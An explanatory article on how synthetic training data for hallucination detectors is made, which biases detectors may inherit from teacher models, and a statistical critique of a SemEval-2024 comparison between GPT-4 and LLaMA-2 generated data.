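# Synthetic Training Data for Factuality Classifiers: Do Teacher Models Pass Their Biases to Detectors?

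## Factuality classifiers and how their training data is synthesised

A factuality classifier, also called a hallucination detector, is a machine-learning model that judges whether a given source supports a piece of text. A hallucination is content in a language model's output that is false or that the source does not support. Developers run these detectors on machine-written summaries and on chatbot answers that draw on retrieved documents. Many detectors are small, because checking every sentence with a large language model is too slow and expensive. Many are trained on examples that a larger model, the teacher, wrote or labelled. Such examples are cheap and plentiful, but a detector trained on them may also learn the teacher's phrasing, the kinds of error it produces most often, and its misjudgements.

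### What goes in and what comes out

A detector takes a source (a document, a sentence or a retrieved passage) and a claim (the sentence or passage under test), and returns a score. *MiniCheck* (2024) presents a 770-million-parameter detector that labels a claim "supported" if its score is above 0.5 and "unsupported" otherwise. In *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), Yang, Liang and colleagues count a claim as unsupported if it contradicts the document or can't be verified from it. Some detectors also mark the unsupported words or add an explanation.

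Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out in *Mycelium*, a study of detection benchmarks, that a claim can be true but unsupported by its source, or supported by a source that is wrong.

*TrueTeacher* (Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues, 2023) includes an example based on a CNN article about a 22-ton firetruck that a water-logged sinkhole nearly swallowed. Los Angeles firefighters and city crews worked for hours to rescue the truck, which was there because of reports of flooding. Two firefighters crawled out through the windows, and nobody was hurt. The article supports the claim "Two firefighters escaped truck through windows; no injuries reported". It does not support a summarisation model's claim that one firefighter has rescued the truck and that its sinking has caused extensive flooding. All the nouns in that claim come from the article, so a detector that only checked for shared vocabulary would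 accept it.

### Why human labels are scarce

The obvious way to train a detector is on real model errors that people have labelled. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, tried this with crowd workers but gave up because the workers disagreed too much. In one of their experiments, agreement was 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Earlier work that they cite had reached 0.75, but only with twelve annotations per example. The researchers therefore labelled 931 development claims and 503 test claims themselves, which left no human-labelled claims for training.

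The supply of annotated data has improved only slightly since then. *MiniCheck* describes the existing datasets of real errors as largely test-only. One exception is RAGTruth, which has roughly 18,000 human-annotated training examples according to *SHAM-Bench* (2026). In July 2026, Yang and colleagues still wrote that the cost and scarcity of annotation were holding detectors back.

Cost is a major reason to use synthetic training data. Zhang, Gangal and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses*, paid $0.20 for each human-annotated chatbot reply and $0.008 for each synthetic one. They also argue that human labels go out of date. A detector built on GPT-3.5 scored an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.78 on errors by models from around 2020, but 0.13 on a late-2023 set that included GPT-4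 output. The sets also differ in other ways, so the age of the models doesn't explain the whole drop. Still, old models' mistakes are probably a poor guide to what new models get wrong.

### Five recipes

Researchers have therefore manufactured their training data. The recipes differ in who writes each class of claim, and in what stands behind the label.

| Recipe | Supported claims written by | Unsupported claims written by | Label comes from |
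|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based corruption | People, plus translation software for paraphrases | A program altering those sentences | The rule |
| Prompted hallucination | People or an earlier system | The teacher | The prompt |
| Prompted faithful paraphrase, paired with a prompted hallucination | The teacher | The teacher | The prompt |
| Ordinary model output | Various ordinary models | The same models | The teacher's judgement |
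| Editing one detail | People | People, except for the detail, which a rule or a model fills in | The assumption that the edit changed the meaning |

Rule-based corruption is the oldest of these methods and needs no teacher model. Kryściński and colleagues took single sentences from news articles, which the articles trivially support, and paraphrased them by translating them into another language and back. A program then made corrupted copies of both the originals and the paraphrases by negating a verb or swapping a pronoun, name or number. They trained a detector called FactCC on the resulting 1,003,355 examples, split almost evenly between supported and corrupted sentences. FactCC reached a class-balanced accuracy of 74% on hand-labelled test claims. The same network got about 52%, barely above chance, when trained on either of two established datasets for related tasks. Because the program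 corrupted paraphrases as well as originals, traces of machine translation appear in both classes and don't help a detector tell them apart.

Large language models made it possible to generate errors by prompting. Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, started from 1,000 good replies in each of three dialogue datasets. They prompted a model with a description of each kind of error (a nonsensical reply, an inconsistent entity, irrelevant content), and it wrote three candidates for each. The same model then scored the candidates and kept the best of each kind, so every good reply was paired with three bad ones. HaluEval, a well-known benchmark from 2023, also pairs machine-written errors with existing good answers.

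Having the teacher write the supported examples as well removes that asymmetry. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite each chatbot reply twice, once faithfully and once with a hallucination. They did this because only 41 of a sample of 100 original replies were faithful enough to serve as supported examples. Using the original replies as the supported class anyway lowered the detector's F1 from 0.762 to 0.683. Rykov, Shishkina and colleagues (2024), in the competition entry *SmurfCat at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, similarly gave GPT-4 one prompt for correct paraphrases and another for incorrect ones. In *MiniCheck*, GPT-4 also writes some of the source documents, and training for the detector *FaithLens* (2025) begins with examples and explanations that a large reasoning model generates without human effort.

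Gekhman and colleagues use the teacher model only to label errors that other models make naturally. They trained five summarisation models, ranging in size from T5-small to T5-11B, and had them summarise news articles. FLAN-PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, then labelled about 1.4 million of the summaries. *RAGognizer* (2026) takes the same approach, using Gemini 2.5 Flash to mark the hallucinated words in answers from Llama and Mistral models.

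The teacher labelled 68% of T5-small's summaries as unsupported, compared with 14% of T5-11B's. Wording typical of T5-small therefore still predicts the label, and a detector could improve its predictions by recognising which model wrote a summary.

The last method keeps a human text and changes one thing in it. Falsesum, one of the older methods that Gekhman and colleagues compare with their own, removes a phrase from a human-written summary and has a trained model fill the gap with either material from elsewhere in the article or something invented. In a current example, *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), every hallucinated sample is a perturbed version of real text and is paired with its factual original. The two texts in such a pair have nearly the same style. However, the labels can be wrong, because an edit doesn't always introduce an error. In the firetruck article, Falsesum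 changed "sinkhole" to "water". The sinkhole was full of water, so the claim was still supported, but it was labelled unsupported in the data.

### Four things a detector could inherit

*Style* is the most discussed bias. If the teacher writes only the unsupported examples, any feature that distinguishes its prose from the human or older text in the other class, such as length or tone, predicts the label. Xie and colleagues call such features shortcuts and warn that a detector will learn them instead of learning to detect errors. Teachers can also repeat odd phrasings. Rykov and colleagues found that more than 9,000 of the word definitions they generated with a fine-tuned LLaMA-2 model opened with "any" or "anything". Such a pattern makes the data repetitive even if it is equally common in both classes, but it is a shortcut only if it is more common in one.

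Synthetic data can also get the *mix of error types* wrong, so that the detector learns real errors in the wrong proportions. Zhang and colleagues sorted hallucinations by pattern and found that adding a new entity accounted for 5% of the patterns in a real system's output. The share was 37% in HaluEval and 67.5% in FADE, two earlier synthetic datasets, and 16% in their own data. A detector trained on FADE would therefore see many examples of an error it would seldom encounter in use. FactCC had the opposite problem. Most of its mistakes involved common-sense errors, which people spot easily but which were underrepresented in its training data because nobody knew how to write them as a rule.

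Labelling mistakes can fall mostly in one class. When Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of GPT-4's supposedly faithful rewrites, only 51 were faithful, whereas 95 of 100 intended hallucinations were hallucinations. Nearly all the wrong labels were therefore in the supported class. The labels in *TrueTeacher* are much better, with 89% correct in a sample of 100, but most of the errors are of the same kind. Of the 50 summaries that the teacher had labelled as supported, 10 were not, while only one of the 50 it had labelled as unsupported was in fact supported. A student that copied this pattern would label too many unsupported texts as supported.

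Gekhman and colleagues tested separately how labels and texts affect a detector's ROC-AUC, the chance that it ranks a random supported claim above a random unsupported one. A detector trained on Falsesum's data scored 80.8. Keeping the texts but using the teacher's labels raised the score to 85.3. Using ordinary model summaries instead, with enough labels flipped to bring label accuracy down to about Falsesum's level, raised it to 85.5. Combining the model summaries with the teacher's labels gave 86.4, so either change alone brought most of the gain.

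Synthetic examples can also be too easy. Rykov and colleagues judged GPT-4's supported paraphrases too straightforward to teach a detector much. Yang and colleagues argue that fixed teachers in general have this problem, because their hallucinations follow set patterns, which the detector learns and then stops improving. They therefore train the generator too, rewarding it for hallucinations that the detector often misses. Rewarding harder examples makes the labelling problem worse, because the easiest way for the generator to earn the reward is to write a faithful answer, which the detector correctly doesn't flag but which enters the data labelled as a hallucination. They had to add checks, for instance that the text omits the correct answer or introduces a name found in neither the question nor the source.

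### A simple model of the score

Some arithmetic helps to show what a style shortcut does. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, split a classifier's prediction into a part that comes from a known bias and a part that comes from everything else. For a detector with two classes, write *e* for the evidence (how the claim's content compares with the source) and *s* for the style of the claim. If *e* and *s* are independent once the label is fixed, Bayes' rule gives

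$$\log\frac{P(\text{sup}\mid e,s)}{P(\text{unsup}\mid e,s)}=\log\frac{P(\text{sup})}{P(\text{unsup})}+\log\frac{P(e\mid\text{sup})}{P(e\mid\text{unsup})}+\log\frac{P(s\mid\text{sup})}{P(s\mid\text{unsup})}$$

In words, the log-odds that a claim is supported equal the prior, plus the weight of the evidence, plus the weight of style.

If a formal turn of phrase occurs in 80% of the supported training claims and 20% of the unsupported ones, its presence multiplies the odds of "supported" by 80/20 = 4, and its absence divides them by 4. With a balanced training set, a claim with 3 to 1 evidence against it has a 25% probability of support on the evidence alone, so the detector flags it. Adding the formal phrase changes the odds to 4 to 3 in favour and raises the probability to 57%, so the claim passes. A plainly worded claim with 3 to 1 evidence in its favour falls from 75% to 43%, so the detector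 flags it.

These adjustments are correct on the training data. But the phrase stops being evidence once both classes use it equally often, for example because one chatbot writes everything the detector now checks in a single register. The correct factor is then 1, but the detector still multiplies the odds by 4. This error can change the verdict in close cases, which are the ones people want a detector for. Where the other evidence is 50 to 1, the odds still favour the same class after being multiplied or divided by 4.

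The proportion of hallucinated examples in the training data can bias a detector even without stylistic cues. The data of Xie and colleagues has three hallucinations for every good reply, which sets the prior odds that a claim is correct at 1 to 3. *Fast and Faithful* (2026), on checking answers over long documents in production, reports that training sources in which nearly every example is hallucinated can bias a detector towards judging answers as hallucinated and lower its F1.

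Clark and colleagues say that the model's independence assumption will often be too strong, and a neural network may give style more or less weight than the formula does. But they also ran an experiment close to the worked example, using natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another and picks one of three labels. They added a marker before the second sentence, and it matched the correct label 80% of the time. The trained classifier scored 86.5% on test data with the same marker and 69.4% when the marker was random. A classifier trained with random markers scored 78.9%, so learning the shortcut raised accuracy by 7.6 points while the marker was still predictive and lowered it by 9.5 points once it wasn't.

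### Bias in the data, in the detector and in use

Three claims are easy to confuse but need separate evidence: that the training data contains a bias, that the detector uses it, and that the detector does worse in practice because of it.

Researchers usually check the data with a claim-only test ("hypothesis-only" in the literature). They train a classifier on the claims without their sources, and if it beats guessing, the wording alone helps predict the labels. But that classifier is a different model from the detector, and it saw only the wording. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, conclude that the test finds correlations in a dataset but cannot show whether a model with the full input relies on them.

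Finding out what a detector uses requires changing its input. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) did this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, using the inference dataset SNLI. A classifier given only the hypothesis, without the source, reached 70% accuracy on SNLI, and one given both reached 91%. They picked test items that simple models could guess from surface cues and rewrote the source so that the right answer changed. The full classifier mostly followed the new source, averaging about 73% accuracy on the edited SNLI items, though accuracy was only 42% where the edit turned "neutral" into "follows from the source". So a model can train on data with many surface cues and still use the evidence much of the time.

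Elazar and colleagues automated the idea by swapping in a source from an unrelated example and counting how often the prediction changed. Over ten datasets and four tasks, reliance on the partial input depended mainly on the dataset, so no single answer will hold for all detectors either. Under the log-odds model, the swap is also an easy test, because an unrelated source is overwhelming evidence against support. A detector could pass it and still rely on style whenever the evidence is closely balanced.

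A detector's reliance on stylistic marks helps if unsupported claims carry the same marks in use as in training, and hurts if they don't. Only a test on natural errors can measure how much it hurts. A poor score on that test proves little by itself, because natural errors may also be subtler, rarer or about other subjects than the synthetic ones. Comparing the detector with a second one trained on similar data without the bias helps isolate the bias's effect. In the marker experiment, the second detector scored 78.9%. Without that figure, the whole fall from 86.5% to 69.4% would look like damage, when part of it was only the loss of accuracy that the marks had added.

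## GPT-4 data against LLaMA-2 data: comparisons between teachers

The most direct way to find out whether a teacher affects a detector is to train the same detector on data that two teachers made in the same way, and compare the accuracies. Rykov and colleagues came close to this in SmurfCat, their entry to a 2024 competition. Their detector did worse after training on paraphrases from GPT-4 than on paraphrases from LLaMA-2-7B, a much weaker model, and they suggested that GPT-4's data "may contain some inherent biases". However, the two datasets differed in much more than the teacher.

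### The competition

SemEval is a yearly workshop where teams compete on language-processing tasks using the same data. *SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, 2024) describes the workshop's hallucination task, SHROOM. The organisers collected English text from models that translated sentences, paraphrased sentences, or wrote dictionary definitions for words in context. Five paid annotators judged whether each of 4,000 outputs contained only information supported by a reference, and the majority vote became the label. The reference was the original sentence for a paraphrase and normally a human-written answer for a translation or definition. An output that leaves something out can still pass this test if the reference supports everything it does contain.

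The contest had two tracks. In the model-aware track, teams knew which model had produced each output and could run it themselves, and in the model-agnostic track they didn't. The outputs came from different models and partly from different kinds of text. Each track had 30,000 unlabelled training examples and 1,500 labelled test items. The labelled validation sets had 499 items in the agnostic track and 501 in the aware track, according to Grigoriadou, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2024), in *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2024 Task 6*.

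On the test sets, answering "not a hallucination" every time would have scored 0.593 in the agnostic track and 0.633 in the aware track. The organisers' baseline, a prompted Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.697 and 0.745, and the best of 42 teams reached 0.847 and 0.813. Annotators were split on about 30% of the items. Mickus and colleagues point out that the top scores are about what a system would get by judging the clear items correctly and guessing on the rest.

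### How the two teachers made their data

Rykov and colleagues had no labelled training set, so they created one. They reduced all three tasks to judging whether the output is a fair paraphrase of the reference.

For the LLaMA-2 data, the researchers trained six LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. Each task had one adapter for faithful text and one for hallucinations. They trained each adapter on 132 to 211 examples from the labelled validation data, with the instruction "Paraphrase" or "Provide an incorrect paraphrase" in front. They read small samples of output to choose the best stage of training, then ran the adapters on the unlabelled sentences to produce 103,262 examples.

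They used GPT-4 (the November 2023 version) only for paraphrases, and prompted it instead of training it. The prompts for correct and incorrect paraphrases both included examples from the contest's labelled data, with an explanation of what was wrong with each incorrect paraphrase. The model had to work through several candidates, explain them and pick the best. The prompt for hallucinations suggested adding information, leaving out something important or slightly changing a number, and reversing the meaning only as a last resort. GPT-4 produced 7,439 hallucinations and 6,279 faithful paraphrases.

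The researchers then filtered the LLaMA-2 data, but not the GPT-4 data. They removed texts longer than 200 tokens and kept at most 500 definitions beginning with "any" or "anything". They also scored every example with the Mutual Implication Score, an existing model that rates how far two sentences imply each other. They kept hallucinations only if they scored between 0.1 and 0.5, and faithful texts only if they scored between 0.7 and 0.9. These ranges exclude examples that are probably mislabelled and very easy ones. Only 6,791 of LLaMA-2's 28,889 paraphrases remained after filtering.

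Every comparison used the same detector, built on E5-Mistral, an embedding model. Such a model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The researchers gave it the reference and the output together, added a classification layer that read the last token's embedding, and trained that layer along with another LoRA adapter.

### The accuracies

| Training data | Examples | Model-agnostic | Model-aware |
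|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 paraphrases | 13,718 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| LLaMA-2 paraphrases | 6,791 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| LLaMA-2 translations | 11,330 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| LLaMA-2 definitions | 17,971 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| LLaMA-2 paraphrases and definitions | 24,762 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-2 paraphrases and translations | 18,121 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| LLaMA-2 translations and definitions | 29,301 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| All LLaMA-2 data | 36,092 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
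| All LLaMA-2 data plus GPT-4 paraphrases | 49,810 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The first two rows compare the teachers. The detector trained on LLaMA-2's paraphrases used half as many examples as the one trained on GPT-4's data, but was 5 points more accurate in one track and 3 points more accurate in the other.

These are almost certainly validation scores. Rykov and colleagues don't name the split in this table, but its best row, 0.83 and 0.77, matches the detector's validation scores in their main results. That detector scored 0.80 and 0.77 on the test set. Rykov and colleagues give no test score for the detector trained on GPT-4 data alone.

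Off-the-shelf E5-Mistral, with no training on either teacher's data, scored 0.81 and 0.80 on the validation sets by judging each pair on the similarity of the two embeddings. Those scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the cut-off on the same items. Even so, training on GPT-4's paraphrases made the model worse, and training on LLaMA-2's paraphrases didn't improve it. In the aware track, every synthetic set made it worse. LLaMA-2's data therefore had problems too, and LLaMA-2's definitions did far more damage than anything GPT-4 wrote.

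### What the researchers saw in GPT-4's text

To explain the result, Rykov and colleagues read part of the GPT-4 data. They found the faithful paraphrases overly formal and intricate. Many of the hallucinations were convoluted, some so much that they ended up with the opposite meaning, and the researchers thought such errors might be hard to detect.

The faithful paraphrases can be both too formal and, as the researchers complained, too straightforward, because a stiff, wordy sentence can still obviously mean the same as the original. The first fault would call for plainer wording and the second for harder examples, but the researchers tested neither remedy. The filter's upper limit of 0.9 would have removed many paraphrases that were too easy, but they applied it only to LLaMA-2's data.

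The paper prints samples from both teachers. These are some of the shorter paraphrases:

| Teacher | Original | Paraphrase | Intended label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | That cannot be in our interest! | It's not beneficial for us! | supported |
| GPT-4 | Mrs Green, you have the floor. | Mrs. Green, you own the flooring. | unsupported |
| LLaMA-2 | We must not allow this to happen. | We must prevent this from happening. | supported |
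| LLaMA-2 | A word of advice. | Give me some advice. | supported |
| LLaMA-2 | Have you found her? | Have you seen her? | unsupported |
| LLaMA-2 | My job? | My job is to carry out the trash. | unsupported |

The GPT-4 example about Mrs Green's flooring contains a strange mistake that a paraphrasing model seems unlikely to make often. Another GPT-4 hallucination changes "written language" to "spoken language", a one-word swap that isn't convoluted. The LLaMA-2 example that invents trash is closer to what the contest was about, because it adds something that wasn't in the original short line. LLaMA-2's labels are less reliable, though. One example pairs "Give me some advice" with "A word of advice". The first is a request, while the second normally introduces advice the speaker is about to give, so the example arguably belongs in the other class.

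Formality alone wouldn't give a classifier a shortcut for telling the two classes apart, because GPT-4 wrote both and the researchers describe both as complicated. If the formal wording did harm, it was more likely by making the training data unlike the contest's items, many of which are casual and short. A contest with formal items might not have shown this problem.

The formality may come from the source sentences rather than from GPT-4. Mickus and colleagues took the sentences for paraphrasing in the aware track from the proceedings of the European Parliament, and those in the agnostic track from film and television subtitles. All eight printed GPT-4 samples look like parliamentary speech (they include "Mr President" and "Mrs Bonino"), while most of LLaMA-2's paraphrases look like subtitles. If the samples are typical, GPT-4 was mostly paraphrasing formal sentences, and it was not wrong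 to keep them formal. GPT-4's data should then have done relatively better in the aware track. The gap is smaller there, but the difference between 3 points and 5 is too small to support a conclusion.

### Other differences between the two sets

The most obvious explanation for GPT-4's lower score is the filter. The LLaMA-2 set contains only the quarter of its paraphrases that an independent model approved, while the GPT-4 set contains everything it wrote. GPT-4 had the larger set, so a shortage of examples can't explain its lower score, but extra examples don't help much if many are mislabelled or trivial.

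LLaMA-2 also had much more human help. Its adapters were trained on 1,017 human-labelled examples, whereas GPT-4 saw a handful of examples in its prompts. The two validation sets contain about 1,017 items, so the adapters had probably seen nearly every item on which the detector was later scored. They generated training data from other sentences, so the validation answers didn't go directly into that data. But the data could still reflect the style of the contest's models and the annotators' idea of a hallucination. Much of that would be useful on new items from the same contest, though some of it would help only on the validation items. A test score for the GPT-4 detector would have helped to separate these two effects.

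Those human labels were useful even without a teacher. Grigoriadou and colleagues generated no data. They trained an existing hallucination detector from Vectara further on the thousand validation items and scored 0.778 and 0.795 on the test sets. The best version of the SmurfCat detector scored 0.80 and 0.77. The starting models were different, but using the labels directly on a detector seems to have improved accuracy roughly as much as using them on a teacher. LLaMA-2's advantage over GPT-4 may therefore come more from a thousand human judgements than from anything about LLaMA-2.

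The prompt told GPT-4 that a hallucination can "exclude some important information", but the contest's rule allows omissions. Where GPT-4 followed that suggestion, the example is mislabeled for this contest, and a detector trained on it would flag harmless omissions. None of the printed samples clearly shows this error, and nobody counted how often it occurred. The adapters avoided the mismatch because they learned from labels that followed the contest's rule.

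GPT-4 didn't agree especially well with the annotators as a judge, either. With a prompt by Rykov and colleagues, it scored 0.74 on the aware validation set, below the untrained embedding model. This is some reason to suspect that it applied the wrong criteria for hallucination in this task, which is a separate problem from an odd style.

Finally, the class balance differed, with hallucinations making up 54% of GPT-4's paraphrases but 42% of LLaMA-2's after filtering. In the log-odds model, the prior odds that a claim is supported are 6,279 to 7,439 (0.84) in the first set and 3,952 to 2,839 (1.39) in the second. A detector trained on GPT-4's set would start with 40% lower odds and flag more claims as hallucinations, although most of the contest's items were supported. Choosing a new cut-off on the validation data would remove this effect. The researchers chose cut-offs that way for the models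 in their ensemble, but they don't say whether they did so for each row of the table.

One might still argue that a developer who uses GPT-4 in the normal way will get something like these differences. The result is then a fair warning to developers who train on GPT-4's output, but weaker evidence about GPT-4 itself. Rykov and colleagues seem to have partly shared this view, since they suggest reducing the bias by putting more examples in the prompts and including explanations for the correct ones too.

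The last two rows of the table also count against a bias in GPT-4's data that does harm wherever it appears. Adding GPT-4's paraphrases to all the LLaMA-2 data left accuracy at 0.77 in the agnostic track and raised it from 0.71 to 0.73 in the aware track. GPT-4's paraphrases made up about 28% of that mixture, which was probably enough for a strong and harmful pattern to show up. But the LLaMA-2 data could have diluted the pattern, and the full LLaMA-2 mixture was a poor starting point, several points below LLaMA-2's paraphrases alone. Adding GPT-4's data to the best mixture, paraphrases and definitions, would have been more informative.

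### Could a gap of 5 points be chance?

On 499 items, a gap of 0.05 amounts to about 25 more correct answers. If the two detectors had been scored on separate sets of that size, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.76\times0.24}{499}+\frac{0.81\times0.19}{499}}\approx 0.026$$

and the 95% interval would run from about 0.00 to 0.10. That is borderline. For the gap of 0.03 in the aware track, the interval would comfortably include zero.

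But both detectors judged the same items, which makes the comparison more precise. Items that both got right, or both got wrong, say nothing about which is better. If *D* is the share of items on which exactly one of them was right, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{D-0.05^2}{499}}$$

Rykov and colleagues don't report *D*. If it was 15%, or about 75 items, the LLaMA-2 detector would have been right on roughly 50 of them and the GPT-4 detector on 25. The standard error would be 0.017 and the interval 0.02 to 0.08. With *D* at 25%, the interval would be 0.01 to 0.09. So the choice of validation items probably doesn't account for the whole gap in the agnostic track. In the aware track, the interval would run from slightly below zero to 0.06 even with *D* at 15%.

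These calculations treat the two trained detectors as fixed, but training the same model again on the same data from a different random start gives a somewhat different detector. In *MALTO at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, Borra, Savelli and colleagues (2024) trained each of their systems for the same contest five times and reported accuracy spreads of ±0.014 to ±0.030. If those figures are standard deviations, two runs of the same recipe would typically differ by 2 to 4 points. Their detectors used DeBERTa rather than E5-Mistral, whose results may have varied less between runs. Rykov and colleagues give one figure per recipe and no spread.

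The paper's own table suggests that the results weren't very steady. Adding LLaMA-2's definitions to its paraphrases raised agnostic accuracy from 0.81 to 0.83, but adding them to paraphrases and translations together lowered it from 0.81 to 0.77. The three kinds of data may really interact, but these changes could just as easily be the variation of a few points that comes with any single training run. With swings of that size, a 5-point gap between two runs is at best weak evidence of a real difference.

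### Other teams in the same contest

Other teams had the ingredients for a swap but didn't carry one out.

Borra and colleagues used SOLAR, an open model with 10.7 billion parameters, to label the 30,000 unlabelled examples of the agnostic track, and GPT-4 to rephrase 500 human-labelled examples. The rephrasing changed both the output and the reference but kept the human label. A detector already trained on natural language inference improved from 0.775 to 0.802 accuracy when it was trained in stages, first on SOLAR's labels, then on GPT-4's rephrasings, and finally on the original human-labelled data. This shows that the combined data, including GPT-4's rephrasings, was useful. It can't show which teacher's contribution mattered, because the two models did different jobs.

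Wei, Chen and colleagues (2024) came second in the agnostic track with the system described in *OPDAI at SemEval-2024 Task 6*. They first tested nine models as judges on the validation data, where agnostic accuracies ranged from 0.649 to 0.747. They improved the prompt for the best one, a 14-billion-parameter mixture of two Mistral models, and used it to label the unlabelled examples. They kept only the examples whose labels stayed the same under different settings and matched those from other strong models. Borra and colleagues likewise chose their labeller, SOLAR, for its accuracy. Neither team trained a detector on labels from the models it rejected, so neither could tell whether a better judge makes a better teacher.

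Wei and colleagues kept the teacher fixed and varied the student. They trained five models on the labels and got agnostic accuracies between 0.764 and 0.806, a range of 4 points. The 7-billion-parameter student beat its 14-billion-parameter teacher, which had scored 0.792. Choosing a different student can thus change accuracy by about as much as the difference between GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 in the SmurfCat table. A teacher's data might also suit one student but not another, which a comparison using a single detector would not show.

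### Newer teachers

GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 were both released in 2023, and teams soon switched to other teachers. In the contest's 2025 successor, participants had to identify the exact hallucinated words in chatbot answers in 14 languages, and the organizers again provided no labelled training data.

*ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes about 48,000 examples from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which answered a question from a retrieved passage and then inserted a hallucination into that answer. In *SmurfCat at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Rykov, Olisov and colleagues (2025) abandoned their team's earlier approach and had GPT-4o write questions and answers from Wikipedia. Various other models answered the questions without the passage, and GPT-4o then marked whatever contradicted its reference answer. The errors in that data are natural, and the teacher supplies the reference answers and the labels. Mo,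 Vorontsov and Zang (2025), in *Team Cantharellus at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, used GPT-4o to construct about 2,000 labelled examples per language, while Pronk, Kamyshanova and colleagues (2025), in *BlueToad at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, used the smaller GPT-4o mini. The teams' scores can't be used to rank these teachers, because each team also used a different detector and method of generating data.

At least two teams worried about depending on a single teacher. The SmurfCat team lists as a limitation that GPT-4o wrote all the questions and did most of the marking, and thinks several models or a group of people would have been more objective. Mo and colleagues warn that relying mostly on GPT-4o may reinforce that model's biases. They noticed that their synthetic answers were often shorter or much longer than the contest's, covered fewer topics and answered simpler questions. Vorontsov tried prompting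 both Gemini and GPT while the team was building its data, but the team didn't vary the teacher across the 21 models it submitted, which differ in their base model and in how much synthetic and human-labelled data they were trained on.

Few studies outside these contests change the training teacher and keep the rest of the recipe fixed. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) proposes a related experiment as future work, in which language models would generate training and test sets for detectors, to be compared across models. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of errors in scientific peer reviews, changes the model that inserts the errors and keeps the rest of the recipe fixed, but only for the test data. All its detectors were trained on data from Qwen3-32B. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* comes closest to offering a ready-made experiment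 with current teachers. Qwen3.5, GLM4.7 and Llama 4 Maverick each altered part of its texts in a single pipeline, to dilute the influence of any one model family. Training one detector on each model's part would come close to changing only the teacher, although the three models worked on different texts.

### What a clean comparison would need

Both teachers should rewrite the same sentences, with the same instructions and examples. If one is trained on a thousand human labels, the other should be too. That may mean comparing two open models, since a developer can't always train a closed one. Both sets should then go through the same filter. Even an identical filter can favour one teacher by removing more of the other's hard examples, so it would help to report results before and after filtering. The filtered sets should have the same number of examples and the same share of hallucinations.

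Label quality should be checked separately from style, because a teacher that often fails to follow the instruction will train a worse detector even if its style is neutral. People could check a few hundred examples from each teacher, or a single judge could relabel both sets, as Gekhman and colleagues did when they put their teacher's labels on Falsesum's texts. If the gap between teachers disappeared after relabelling, wrong labels were the cause, but if it remained, it would more likely come from style or the choice of errors. Formality is easy to test by rewriting GPT-4's paraphrases in plain language, without changing their meaning or labels, and training the detector again.

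The scoring should use items from more than one register that neither the teachers nor the filter's designers have seen, and at least two different detectors should be trained on each teacher's data. Each detector needs several runs. With a run-to-run standard deviation of about 0.018, near the middle of what Borra and colleagues found, seven runs per teacher would bring the standard error of the difference below one point. If exactly one of the two detectors being compared is right on 15% of the items, about 1,300 items are enough to detect a true gap of 3 points 80% of the time. The 2024 contest's test sets had 1,500 items per track, so the missing test score for the GPT-4 detector would have been more precise than the validation score in the table.

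## Whether wording alone gives the label away

The claim-only test takes less work than swapping teachers, because it needs only one dataset and a classifier that sees the claims without their sources. Running it on the GPT-4 paraphrases from SmurfCat, for example, would quickly show whether the faithful ones are worded differently from the hallucinated ones.

The test can show only that a clue is available. Rewording a claim without changing its meaning can show whether a detector uses it.

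### Clues that people left

The test comes from research on natural language inference, where it exposed problems in human-written text. To build SNLI, researchers showed crowd workers a photo's caption and asked for three new sentences: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. For a factuality detector, the caption would be the source and each new sentence a claim, and only the definitely true sentences would count as supported.

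In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that uses only the words and word pairs in each claim. It labeled 67% of SNLI's test claims correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text, it scored about 53%, compared with 35% for the most common label.

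The workers found quick ways to write each kind of sentence. For a true one, they made the caption vaguer, so that a dog became an animal and three people became "at least three people". For a possible one, they added a motive or an adjective. For a false one, they often negated something or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts nearly any other activity shown in a photo. Length was also a clue, since 60% of the true sentences had seven tokens or fewer, while the median for the possible ones was nine.

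The instructions probably caused some of this. They included an example about two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the true sentence and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as the false one. The words "animal" and "outdoors" were among the strongest signs of a true claim in the finished dataset.

Adam Poliak and colleagues ran the test on ten inference datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). On six of them, the claim-only classifier did significantly better than always choosing the most common label. The researchers recommended comparing every new inference model with a version given only the claim.

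### Clues that language models leave

Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, repeated the SNLI exercise with language models instead of crowd workers. They gave GPT-4, Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion) nearly the same instructions, including the example about the dogs. Each model wrote three claims for a third of SNLI's training captions, producing 133,629 training examples. The researchers dropped a fourth model, PaLM 2, because too many of its labels were wrong.

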